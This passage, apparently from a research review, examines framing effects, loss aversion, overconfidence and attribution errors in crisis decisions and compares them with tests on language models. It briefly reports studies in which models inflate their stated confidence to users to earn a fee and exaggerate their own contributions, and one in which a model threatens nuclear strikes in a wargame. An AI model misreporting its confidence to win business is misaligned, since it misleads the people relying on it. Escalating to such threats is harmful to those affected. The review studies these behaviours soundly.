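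| Scenario | Gain frame (safe / middle / riskiest) | Loss frame (safe / middle / riskiest) |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime crisis | 54.6 / 45.4 / 0 | 24.2 / 75.0 / 0.8 |
| Border dispute | 67.5 / 32.5 / 0 | 25.2 / 74.8 / 0 |
| Border dispute in French | 40.0 / 56.7 / 3.3 | 24.8 / 68.8 / 6.4 |
| Trade route | 82.1 / 17.9 / 0 | 88.0 / 12.0 / 0 |
| Business merger | 62.4 / 37.6 / 0 | 65.6 / 34.4 / 0 |
| Career change | 41.6 / 52.0 / 4.8 | 87.2 / 12.0 / 0 |
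| Championship game | 88.8 / 10.4 / 0.8 | 8.0 / 6.4 / 85.6 |

The loss frame raised the share of answers that matched the adversary's forces from 45% to 75% in the maritime crisis and from 33% to 75% in the border dispute. Both increases are large and in the direction that prospect theory predicts. In the trade dispute, the share fell slightly, from 18% to 12%.

Payne also scored the options from 0 (least risky) to 2 (most risky) and subtracted each model's average score in the gain frame from its average in the loss frame. A positive difference means the model took more risk when losing.

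| Model | Maritime | Border | Border (French) | Trade | Merger | Career | Championship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.28 | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.48 | +1.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.44 | +0.64 | +0.40 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.56 | +1.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | +0.40 | +0.56 | +0.45 | +0.08 | −0.24 | −0.60 | +1.68 |
| GPT-4o | +0.23 | +0.43 | +0.12 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.37 | +1.84 |
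| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.24 | +0.24 | −0.16 | −0.36 | +0.12 | −0.52 | +1.40 |

With 25 answers per version, many of the smaller shifts could be due to chance. Nine of the 20 geopolitical shifts were statistically significant in the predicted direction, all in the maritime and border scenarios. One other shift, Gemini's in the trade dispute, was significant in the opposite direction.

### Do the tables support the paper's reading?

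Payne concludes that the models acquired prospect theory's bias along with human language, and that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but the second claim doesn't fit the tables. The largest effect by a wide margin was in the championship game, where choice of the riskiest option rose from under 1% to 86%. In the career scenario, the effect reversed in all five models, which chose safer options when their prospects were getting worse. This reversed effect was larger on average than the effect in either English-language military crisis.

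Those two civilian results also suggest an explanation that doesn't require a distorted view of losses. The models may have given whatever advice people would consider sensible in the situation. A coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left should take risks, because cautious play guarantees defeat. GPT-4o justified the all-out attack as the only realistic chance, although none of the options could close a 15-point gap. In the gain frame the game is tied, so the two frames describe different games. Someone in a shrinking industry should usually take the secure job.

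The military frames have the same problem. In the maritime crisis, the adversary holds waters that "belong to" the model's state in the loss frame, while in the gain frame its provocation is an opportunity to extend control over disputed waters. Many uninvolved observers would find it easier to justify using force to defend one's own territory than to seize someone else's. One of o3's answers in a loss frame described the matching option as proportional and legally defensible as self-defence. Some of the rise from 33% to 75% may therefore be a reasonable response to different facts, and the experiment can't separate that part from the bias.

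Nor did the models choose what prospect theory recommends. Suppose a state regards two points of territory as its own and will lose both unless its chosen option succeeds. The 1992 values then rank the options like this:

| Option | Value in the gain frame | Value in the loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 0.543 | −3.21 |
| Match | 0.421 | −3.11 |
| Escalate | 0.535 | −2.59 |

The theory ranks matching last in the gain frame and escalation clearly first in the loss frame. The models matched in a third to nearly half of their gain-frame answers, and in the three English-language crises they escalated once in 720 valid decisions. Payne suggests that the language of diplomacy prompts a model to act as a responsible statesman, which makes it less inclined to gamble. Also, the options are equal only in territory. Escalation could bring casualties, sanctions and a wider war, which the points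 don't count, and o3 mentioned all three when it chose to negotiate. Once those harms are included, escalation is a worse option, so avoiding it is not evidence about attitudes to risk.

Payne makes a good case that the models had not merely memorised the textbook finding that people gamble when losing, since they would then have gambled in the career and trade scenarios too. Their risk-taking also varied too much between scenarios to be explained by a single general bias.

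The French version had more escalation, 6% in the loss frame and 3% in the gain frame. Payne suspects that French writing treats escalation as more acceptable. But the framing effect was smaller in French than in English, because the models already chose force in 60% of their gain-frame answers. The test used only one scenario and one translation, so the translation's wording could explain both differences.

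The paper's description of Claude as "hawkish" similarly confuses how much force a model uses with how much its choices shift between frames. Both versions of Claude had the largest shifts in all three military scenarios, but a model can shift a great deal and still use less force than the others. The paper reports the level of force only for all five models together, so its tables don't show which model was most inclined to fight. Claude's sensitivity to the frame is closer to the definition of a hawkish bias than of hawkish behaviour.

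No people answered these scenarios, so nobody knows whether 30 or 42 percentage points is larger or smaller than the effect in people. Researchers have instead compared people and models on an older framing task about an epidemic. The models' readiness to negotiate may depend on the format, since models in the later nuclear tournament never conceded.

### The version without words

Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in mathematical notation, with no islands, rivals or jobs, and the framing effect disappeared. When the models could call the options equally good, they did so in 396 of 400 answers. When they had to choose, they took the guaranteed half point in every valid answer, in both frames. Payne infers that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios and that the models reason well without that language.

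The control is weaker than it looks because the notation also specified how to value the outcomes. It defined the value of a change as equal to its size, and the models had to choose the option with the highest expected value. This rule requires risk neutrality, and o3's answers cite it as the reason for indifference. A person who followed the same rule would show no framing effect either. A fairer test would remove the story but let the model decide how much a loss matters.

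Calculating expected values didn't prevent framing effects in the models' answers to the scenarios with words. By Payne's count, o3 worked out the expected values in about 85% of its answers to the military scenarios, but it still took more risk in the loss frame. The three options had the same expected value, so o3 couldn't choose between them by calculation and had to rely on the story.

### Loss aversion in newer models

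Plain lotteries over money avoid most of these difficulties. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between sure amounts and even-odds gambles of £0.20 to £12. They simulated 30 participants with each model and estimated λ from the gambles that mixed a gain with a loss. Yechiam and Tarabeih used a simpler test, in which a model accepts or rejects a coin toss that would either win $6 or lose between $2 and $10. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted the whole of prospect theory to seven models' choices between pairs of lotteries.

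| Who made the choices | λ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 students (median) | 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman |
| GPT-4o | 1.09 | Yechiam and Tarabeih |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | Marks and Vollberg |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | Marks and Vollberg |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | Marks and Vollberg |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | Marks and Vollberg |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | Marks and Vollberg |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | Marks and Vollberg |
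| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | Marks and Vollberg |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.00 | Wang and colleagues |

Most of the estimates are close to 1, so these models weigh gains and losses almost equally. Marks and Vollberg's highest estimate, for Llama 4 Maverick, deserves little trust because no version of the theory fitted that model's choices well. Most of the models they tested preferred a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, as GPT-4o and o3 did in the symbolic test. This is ordinary risk aversion, which doesn't require loss aversion.

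The results of Wang and colleagues are much more scattered. The theory described the choices of two of their seven models too poorly for the estimates to be meaningful. A λ of 0.01 would mean that a model gives losses almost no weight, and Wang and colleagues treat that value as a sign of irregular answers. GPT-5 Mini's λ of 4.00 is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step but forbade them to calculate expected values. If such calculation keeps λ near 1, banning it could make loss aversion appear, although the studies also used different lotteries. This possibility matters for crises because Payne's models calculated expected values in only about 20% to 35% of their geopolitical answers, compared with 70% to 80% in the merger and career scenarios.

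Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same lotteries to 20 models and 360 Americans and found a sharp divide between conversational models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models chose almost exactly as a maximiser of expected money would. The correlation with such a maximiser's choices was between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for people. The conversational models' choices did not closely match people's either, since no leading model's choices correlated with the human ones above 0.42. Ge and colleagues traced the divide to training in mathematical reasoning by comparing open models from the same family.

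Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models are hardly affected by whether a lottery involves gains or losses, while conversational models are strongly affected and people fall nearer the reasoning models. They tested this by turning gains into equal losses and counting an answer as consistent if the preference flipped. Someone who maximises expected money would switch, because the lottery with the larger expected gain becomes the one with the larger expected loss. But someone who prefers safety with gains and gambles with losses would also switch, so a high score does not rule out the pattern described by prospect theory. The close match between reasoning models' choices and expected value is better evidence that these models lack that pattern.

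This seems to conflict with Payne's finding that thinking models were no less prone to framing than the others. The difference in test design probably explains why. Calculation identifies the best choice when one lottery is worth more, as in Ge and colleagues' test, but not when every option is worth 0.5. Real crises rarely come with stated probabilities, so a model's skill with lotteries may be a poor guide to how it would advise a government.

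Language models have so far shown the reverse of the endowment effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3, a small reasoning model, to price the same objects as a seller and as a buyer. It set lower prices as a seller than as a buyer, and other reasoning models showed a similar trend. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them name a fair price rather than a self-interested one. Qwen3 also showed little loss aversion in mixed gambles, but it rejected every gamble when a prompt told it to feel fear.

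Marks and Vollberg found another reversal when they asked models how each outcome would feel. Eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas people in the same kind of experiment rate the two about equally. This tendency looks specific to models, but in the two models they tested further, it largely went away when the model rated many outcomes together, and it hardly appeared in the models' choices.

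How far models differ from people also depends on the average human λ, which is disputed. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite a meta-analysis of 150 studies that puts it at 1.96 and another of 17 studies that puts it at 1.31. They also cite a re-analysis of the larger set, which Yechiam co-wrote, that finds only 1.07 when the possible gains and losses are of equal size. A model's measured λ also depends partly on what it has just read. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o read the abstract of one of these papers and answer based on it, its λ rose from 1.09 to 1.79 with the paper that reports 1.96 and fell to 1.04 with the one that reports 1.07.

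If the human figure is 1.07, most of the models in the table are about as loss-averse as people, and concession aversion is a minor obstacle. A side that gives up 10 units would want about 11 in return, rather than 25. The losing side would be just as ready to gamble, because λ cancels out of a choice between two losses.

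## Overconfidence about winning

The lotteries in those experiments had stated odds, but leaders in a crisis have to estimate their own. Kahneman and Renshon expect leaders to overestimate their chances of winning because of positive illusions, the first bias on the pair's list. These illusions come in three forms.

### The three illusions

Inflated self-assessment is the most familiar of them. Most people think they are better than average at making decisions and negotiating. Kahneman and Renshon cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. They call this a statistical impossibility, but it is impossible only if "average" means the median, since a few very bad teachers could pull the mean below almost everyone else.

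The illusion of control is an exaggerated sense of how far results depend on one's own actions. In one experiment, people who pressed a button to make a certain colour appear on a screen thought they had substantial influence over the colour, even when a computer determined it. People also bet more willingly on a die when they roll it themselves. Stress leads people to favour strategies that make them feel in control, including ones that produce worse results. In a contest, each side tends to think the result depends mostly on its own efforts, even when the opponent's matter just as much.

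Unrealistic optimism is the belief that good things are more likely, and bad things less likely, to happen to oneself than to others. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, but only about a third succeed. One cause is "reference group neglect", in which people think about their own skill and forget that their competitors are skilled too.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, whom Kahneman and Renshon cite, found similar errors in leaders' judgments about war. Leaders often overestimate their military strength, their will to fight and the loyalty of their allies, and underestimate the cost of war.

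### When two optimists cannot agree

Kahneman and Renshon write that wars generally occur when each side thinks it will probably win, or at least when the two sides' estimates of their own chances sum to more than 100%. They allow for rare exceptions in which a side fights for honour or ideology knowing that it will lose. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, also give overconfidence as a reason states fight instead of reaching a bargain. But the 100% rule leaves out the costs of fighting, which also affect whether states go to war.

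Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The winner of a war would take all of it, and the war would cost each side 10 whoever won. State A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, and state B puts its own chance at 0.6. Each will refuse any settlement worth less than what it expects from fighting:

A's minimum: 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60

B's minimum: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

Together they demand at least 110, and there is only 100 to divide, so no split satisfies both.

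For the general case, let V be the value of the territory, p_A and p_B each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, and c_A and c_B their costs of war. No peaceful split exists if the two minimum demands add up to more than V:

(p_A × V − c_A) + (p_B × V − c_B) > V

Dividing by V and rearranging gives

p_A + p_B − 1 > (c_A + c_B) / V

The left side is the excess optimism, which is zero when both estimates are accurate. The right side is the combined cost of war as a share of the prize. In the example, the excess is 0.3 and the cost share is 0.2. If the estimates were 0.6 and 0.5, they would still sum to more than 1, but the sides would demand only 50 and 40, leaving 10 to bargain over. A sum above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of war.

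Overconfidence on one side can be enough to prevent a bargain. If A's true chance of winning is 0.6 but A believes it is 0.9, and B correctly estimates its own chance at 0.4, their minimum demands are 80 and 30, and no bargain can meet both. A's overconfidence doesn't prevent a bargain if B is pessimistic enough to offset it.

Two probabilities can't sum to more than 2, so the excess over 1 can't be greater than 1. This means that overconfidence about winning can't rule out a settlement when the combined costs of war are at least as large as the prize. It therefore can't explain a nuclear war over a province unless leaders also underrate the costs or are too sure that the other side will back down first. Underrating costs matters in smaller wars too. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, the sides could settle when they expected costs of 10 each, but if each expects a cost of only 4, they demand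 56 and 46, which total more than the prize of 100, and the bargain fails.

The condition applies to any optimism, whether or not it comes from a bias. One government may have a secret weapon and the other a secret ally, and each may be estimating its chances sensibly from what it knows. But when a government sees its opponent preparing to fight, it learns that the opponent may have grounds for confidence, and it should usually lower its own estimate. Growing more confident as the opponent makes its case is harder to justify.

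### The 2006 wargame

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues tested the link between overconfidence and attack in an experimental wargame in 2006. According to Kahneman and Renshon, the players came from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and not all were students. Each player led a fictional country for six rounds. In every round they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth among the military, infrastructure and cash reserves. They were paid to take part and expected a bonus if they won, which was possible with various strategies.

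Before the game, the players ranked themselves against the others. Their average rank can reveal overconfidence in the group even when nobody knows how good each player is. If 100 players ranked themselves accurately from 1 to 100, the average would be 50.5, so a better average means that some of them overrated themselves. The players were too optimistic overall, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident.

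Kahneman and Renshon add in a footnote that this effect was statistically significant only for men. In their own summary, the experimenters report, without that restriction, that more overconfident players were more likely to attack. They separately report that men were more overconfident and attacked more. In *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game*, McDermott, Johnson and colleagues (2007) also found that men were much more likely to act aggressively and that aggression rose with testosterone. Men have far more testosterone than women, so a link across a mixed group could reflect some other difference between the sexes.

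The experiment shows that confidence and attacking are correlated, but not that confidence causes attacks. The researchers measured players' confidence rather than assigning it, so a competitive temperament could have produced both the confidence and the attacks. Players might also have expected to do well because they already planned to attack.

Selection could explain part of the gap in confidence between attackers and other players. If players' estimates are right on average but scattered, those who guess too high will see more to gain from attacking, so attackers will look overconfident even though the group has no bias. Selection can't explain why the players as a whole expected too much. Selection also affects which states start real wars, because those that overestimate their chances are disproportionately likely to attack. Players risking a bonus may be more careless than a government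 risking a city, although Kahneman and Renshon's evidence about stress suggests that higher stakes would not necessarily help.

### Models' confidence in their own answers

A language model can be confident about facts, about events it forecasts as an outsider, and about its own chances in a contest. It could be well calibrated in one of these cases and poorly calibrated in another. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence turn out to be right.

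*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reviews studies of how well language models' confidence matches their accuracy. In these studies, the probabilities that base models assign to their answers to factual questions match their accuracy reasonably closely, but the match worsens after post-training on human preferences. Models that state their confidence in words remain overconfident under various prompts. Most of the studies tested models that are now several generations old.

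*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming problems before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success, though most predicted better than chance which problems they would solve. Successive Claude models became less overconfident, while GPT and Llama models showed no trend.

Agents that carry out longer tasks make the same error. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks and found that predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. Agents remain overconfident even after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini estimated a 77% chance that it had succeeded on tasks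 it had just finished, while the actual success rate was 22%.

These results look like inflated self-assessment, but they involve no opponent. An agent that is overconfident about its code might still judge a rival army realistically.

### Forecasting from the outside

The best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but a gap at least this large would be very common if the teams were equally good (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

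The tie is between selected teams. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found a likely tie, on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding forecasting record. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human scores on that benchmark date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasts, but its objection is fair. It doesn't affect the Metaculus result, which used current human forecasters.

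A typical Metaculus question from spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots had no side to support and could not affect the answer. Advice in a crisis, by contrast, usually depends on a conditional forecast, such as whether the adversary will withdraw if the navy blockades a port. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists such forecasts among the open problems and says researchers need to learn how far AI's success carries over to less traditional questions.

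### Confidence on one side of a debate

Prasad and Nguyen had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate six policy motions from assigned sides. Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one it placed a private "bet" from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two bets in a debate should add up to 100. If they add up to more, at least one debater is overconfident, regardless of who argued better.

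They ran 60 debates under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates with both sides above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| A model against its copy, with a prompt that the two are equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| The same, with a prompt that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| A model against its copy, with each side seeing the other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

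If the two sides in the bargaining example were as confident as these debaters, they would often go to war. When different models debated each other, their closing bets averaged 0.833 on each side, an excess of about 0.67, so the combined costs of war would have to reach two-thirds of the prize before the sides could settle. Only the debaters that had read the exact odds would typically have settled at costs of 10 each, because their closing excess was about 0.14. This is an illustration, since the models were debating policy and had nothing to divide.

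The debaters also seemed to neglect the strength of the competition. In another variant, the prompt described the opponent as a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was again a copy of the debater itself. The average opening bet was 63.9, almost the same as against an equal. This resembles the reference group neglect that Kahneman and Renshon describe in people.

Prasad and Nguyen compare the models with American college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average in an earlier study. The models' average was similar, but their answers varied much less. The standard deviation was about 8 points for the opening bets in debates between different models, compared with 35 for the students. Many students must have expected to lose, while nearly all the models expected to win.

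Gemini 2.0 Flash began underconfident, although its bets varied a great deal. In Prasad and Nguyen's figures, it opened at 43 against a copy of itself and at 36 when the prompt gave the odds as 50%. They nonetheless write that all the models began overconfident.

The rise in confidence during the debates is less clear evidence of overconfidence than the high opening bets. When a model placed its later bets, it had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's speech from the same round, so it had seen one more speech in its favour than against it. This may explain some of the rise, though a careful debater would have allowed for the speech it hadn't seen.

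The format of the bets is another weakness. The prompt asked models to think of them as dollar amounts, and a gambler maximizing expected winnings at even odds should stake everything once the chance of winning passes 50%. A model that bet 75 might therefore have been less than 75% confident. But the models probably treated the scale as a probability, since they bet 50 on average when the prompt gave them a 50% chance of winning.

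A model may also state more confidence than its own reasoning supports because it benefits from doing so. In the debates, the average bet barely changed when both sides could see the bets, which suggests little deliberate bluffing. But *The Confidence Game* (2026) found frequent exaggeration when models could earn a fee. It told a model its true probability of getting a task right and let it choose what confidence to report to a user, who would then decide whether to delegate the task. In 75 of 100 settings, a model with poor chances reported high confidence at least half the time. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models exaggerated their own contributions and became more aggressive when the prompt told them they were competing, but hardly did so otherwise. An adviser that exaggerates to win business misleads a leader as much as one that has misjudged the odds, but the two problems would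 need different fixes.

### Does a good forecaster overrate its own side?

No published crisis game seems to have asked models to estimate a side's chance of winning, once as an outsider and once as a party to the conflict. The debates can't substitute for that test, because they used models without added software from early 2025, when the best Metaculus bots still trailed the professionals by about 18 to 20 points. The bots that matched the professionals in 2026 are newer and often have specialised software around them. They may have lost the bias, or they may never have faced a question that would bring it out.

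In the debates, models told that their chance of winning was 50% began with an average estimate of 50%, so they could adopt an outsider's estimate when they had one. By the end, their average had risen to 57%. Arguing for a side may have raised their confidence, although the missing speech could account for a shift of that size.

The experiment would be simple to run. A researcher would give one model the same crisis three times, as a neutral analyst, as an adviser to state A and as an adviser to state B, and ask each time for A's chance of winning. The effect of having a side is then

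own-side effect = chance given to A by A's adviser − chance given to A by the neutral analyst

with the same calculation for B. If the analyst says 50%, A's adviser 65% and B's adviser 35% (invented numbers), each adviser has added 15 points to its own side, and the excess optimism is 0.3. The advisers would need the same facts as the analyst, since secret information could justify a difference.

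Parts of the nuclear tournament come close to showing overconfidence about winning. Payne asked each model to forecast its opponent's next move, not the outcome, and one model tended to predict too little aggression while another predicted too much. In a game against its own copy, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and that its intellectual approach might make it overconfident. In the same turn, it threatened a nuclear strike on the adversary's cities. Payne interprets the remark as self-awareness that failed to produce restraint. But the briefing for one of the two leaders describes a president with an "intellectual approach to strategy", so Claude may have been repeating the description of its role.

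In another game, Claude held a large territorial lead one turn before the deadline and thought itself close to total victory. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Claude seems overconfident here, but a single defeat can't show whether its estimate was too high, because favourites sometimes lose. To test this, Payne's format would need models to state their probability of winning on every turn, so that researchers could compare those probabilities with the results of many games.

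There is better evidence that such estimates would influence a model's advice. *The Prompt War* (2025) gave a model 640 short scenarios covering five kinds of military intervention, from pre-emptive war to supporting a partner, and ran each one 100 times. The model favoured invasion more when the scenario gave a high probability of victory. Its answers also varied more between runs in those scenarios. The researcher supplied the odds, so the experiment did not test whether the model would have estimated them correctly. But the result suggests that a model that overrated its own side would recommend war more often.

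Simple contest games could provide the missing comparison between models and people. In a Tullock contest, two players spend money to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. In an all-pay auction, the higher spender wins outright. In both games, neither player gets back what they spent, much as in a war. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games and found none that used either game.

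## Reading hostile intent into an adversary's actions

A leader who correctly estimates the odds of winning can still start a needless war by misjudging what the adversary wants. Two biases on the 2009 list lead to this mistake. In the fundamental attribution error, people give too little weight to an adversary's situation when explaining its actions. In the illusion of transparency, they think their own intentions are more obvious than they are.

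### The Castro essays

In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked people to read short essays that either supported or opposed Fidel Castro, and to estimate what each writer really thought of him. They told some readers that the writers had chosen their side freely, and told others that the writers had been assigned one. An assigned essay is almost no evidence of its writer's opinion, yet readers' estimates still followed the side the essay took. Kahneman and Renshon describe the difference between the two conditions as minor.

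One explanation is that people start by assuming that an act reflects the person, then adjust too little for the situation. Another is that people notice the act more than the situation. Kahneman and Renshon cite studies suggesting that careful thought is not a good remedy. Students who had learned about the error went on making it. In a computer game, people who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies became more suspicious of them and more confident in their own mistaken judgments. A cabinet that spends a week discussing an enemy's intentions may therefore end up judging them less accurately.

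Daniel Heradstveit reported the same pattern in 1981 from interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. The activists explained an adversary's hostile acts mainly by its character and its friendly acts mainly by its circumstances, which matches the laboratory findings about disliked people. Hawks who reason this way can claim that both hostile and friendly acts support their view.

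The interviews are closer to real conflict than the essays, but they are weaker evidence of error because nobody knows how much of the hostility the activists saw was real. Jones and Harris, by contrast, knew that the assigned essays revealed little about their writers.

### A mistake in updating

The cost of the error is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 30% chance that a neighbouring state is hostile and a 70% chance that it is merely frightened. The neighbour then mobilises its army. A hostile state would do so 80% of the time and a frightened one 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the belief the leader should now hold:

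new belief = (prior × chance if hostile) / (prior × chance if hostile + (1 − prior) × chance if frightened)

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36

Mobilisation is weak evidence of hostility because frightened states mobilise nearly as often as hostile ones. Now suppose the leader overlooks the fright and thinks that a state with no hostile aims would mobilise only 10% of the time:

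(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

This leader began with the same prior and was right about how hostile states behave, so the whole difference comes from one wrong figure about how people act under pressure. The difference grows if the neighbour takes a second, equally telling step. The correct estimate of the probability that it is hostile then rises to 0.43, and the mistaken estimate rises to 0.96.

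The same wrong figure makes the leader too trusting if the neighbour does not mobilise. The leader's belief that the neighbour is hostile should then fall from 0.30 to 0.18, but it falls to 0.09 because the leader expects almost every peaceful state to stay calm. Neglecting an adversary's fear therefore does not always make a leader more hawkish.

The reversal Heradstveit found removes this counterweight. A leader who thinks the neighbour held back only because it had to will treat restraint as equally likely from a hostile state and a frightened one. Restraint therefore leaves the belief at 0.30, so suspicion can rise but not fall.

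### The advance to the Yalu

People know that others can't see into their minds, but they don't make enough allowance for this. Kahneman and Renshon cite a game in which players who lied overestimated how obvious their lies were. In another study, negotiators overestimated how well the other side understood what they wanted, even when they had a reason to hide it. A government with peaceful aims may therefore assume that others already know this and see no need to reassure them.

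Their historical example is the Korean War. In 1950, American-led United Nations forces drove north towards the Yalu River, Korea's border with China. China had warned that it would intervene if any forces other than South Korean ones crossed the 38th parallel, which divided the two Koreas. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the Chinese must have been certain that these forces were no threat to them. China sent in almost 800,000 troops and at one point pushed the Americans and South Koreans well south of Seoul.

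Acheson's memoir is imperfect evidence, since memoirists also defend their own decisions. China might also have intervened even if it had believed the Americans, because an army on its border could receive new orders. But the case shows that a government's knowledge of its own aims is of little use to its adversary.

The illusion of transparency can also produce the false 10% in the updating example. Suppose states A and B are both only frightened. A mobilises and assumes B can see that the move is defensive. When B mobilises in response, A doesn't attribute this to fear, because it thinks B has nothing to fear. A's probability that B is hostile rises from 0.30 to 0.77. B makes the same mistake about A, so each state is now about three-quarters sure, wrongly, that the other is hostile.

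Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a repeated security dilemma game and found less conflict when the players could send messages, which let them signal their intentions and reciprocate cooperation. This is some evidence that reassurance works on models. It doesn't show that they misread each other when they can't communicate, because caution can be reasonable when the other player's intentions are unclear.

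### Blame and motive in tests on models

There is little direct evidence on whether models make these errors. No published study seems to have given current models a version of the Castro experiment with states in place of writers. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) used models to score people's answers to a standard psychological questionnaire, which measures how much hostile intent people see in ambiguous events, but it did not test how the models themselves would answer. The available tests cover related judgments, mostly about blame in everyday life or at work.

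*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in spirit to Jones and Harris. It put 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame to 32 models to test whether they make allowances for orders and ignorance. In one story, a general who doesn't know that workers are inside a building lets a platoon leader choose the target. The platoon leader knows about the workers and orders a soldier, who also knows, to fire on the building. A model that didn't take the order into account would blame the soldier as much as the platoon leader.

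The models agreed with human judgments only partly, and larger models agreed more. In some models, Yu and colleagues found internal signals for factors such as intention and coercion. Changing these signals shifted the models' judgments in the direction that theories of human blame predict. So models respond to circumstances, but a measure of agreement can't show whether they give circumstances too little or too much weight. The human answers came from two psychology experts, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both agreed. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes the disputed cases, where a bias would be most likely to show.

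Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether language models, like people, explain their own failures differently from those of others. They wrote 200 records of failed tasks in which either the AI agent or its circumstances could have been at fault. Six models judged each record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. In 5% to 31% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task, a model blamed circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the auditor. The opposite switch occurred in 1% to 10% of cases.

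Random inconsistency would produce both switches equally often, so subtracting the rate of one from the rate of the other gives the effect of the role. For GPT-5.1, the effect was 4 percentage points when the agent had been working for a human and 20 when it had been working with another agent. Across all six models, the effect ranged from 4 to 26 points, always in the same direction as the bias in humans.

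This is the clearest sign of a human-like attribution error in models, but some of the effect may come from the model following its role, since an auditor's job is to find faults in the agent. No people judged the same records, so the size of the human effect is unknown. GPT-5.1 also blamed the agent from both positions in 94% of the cases involving a human user, which looks more like deference to users than a defence of itself.

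Older tests give similar results but add little. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o scored 0.18 for the fundamental attribution error and 0.48 for framing, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias). *Talent or Luck?* (2025) compared three sizes of Llama, Meta's open model, and found that the larger ones attributed success and failure more to the person and less to luck or the difficulty of the task. The test stories did not establish the real cause, so this change in preference is not necessarily a growing error.

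*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) found attribution biases in Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma when they classified messages. The biases shrank when the prompt included the user's goal and the message's context.

### Models can be less suspicious than people

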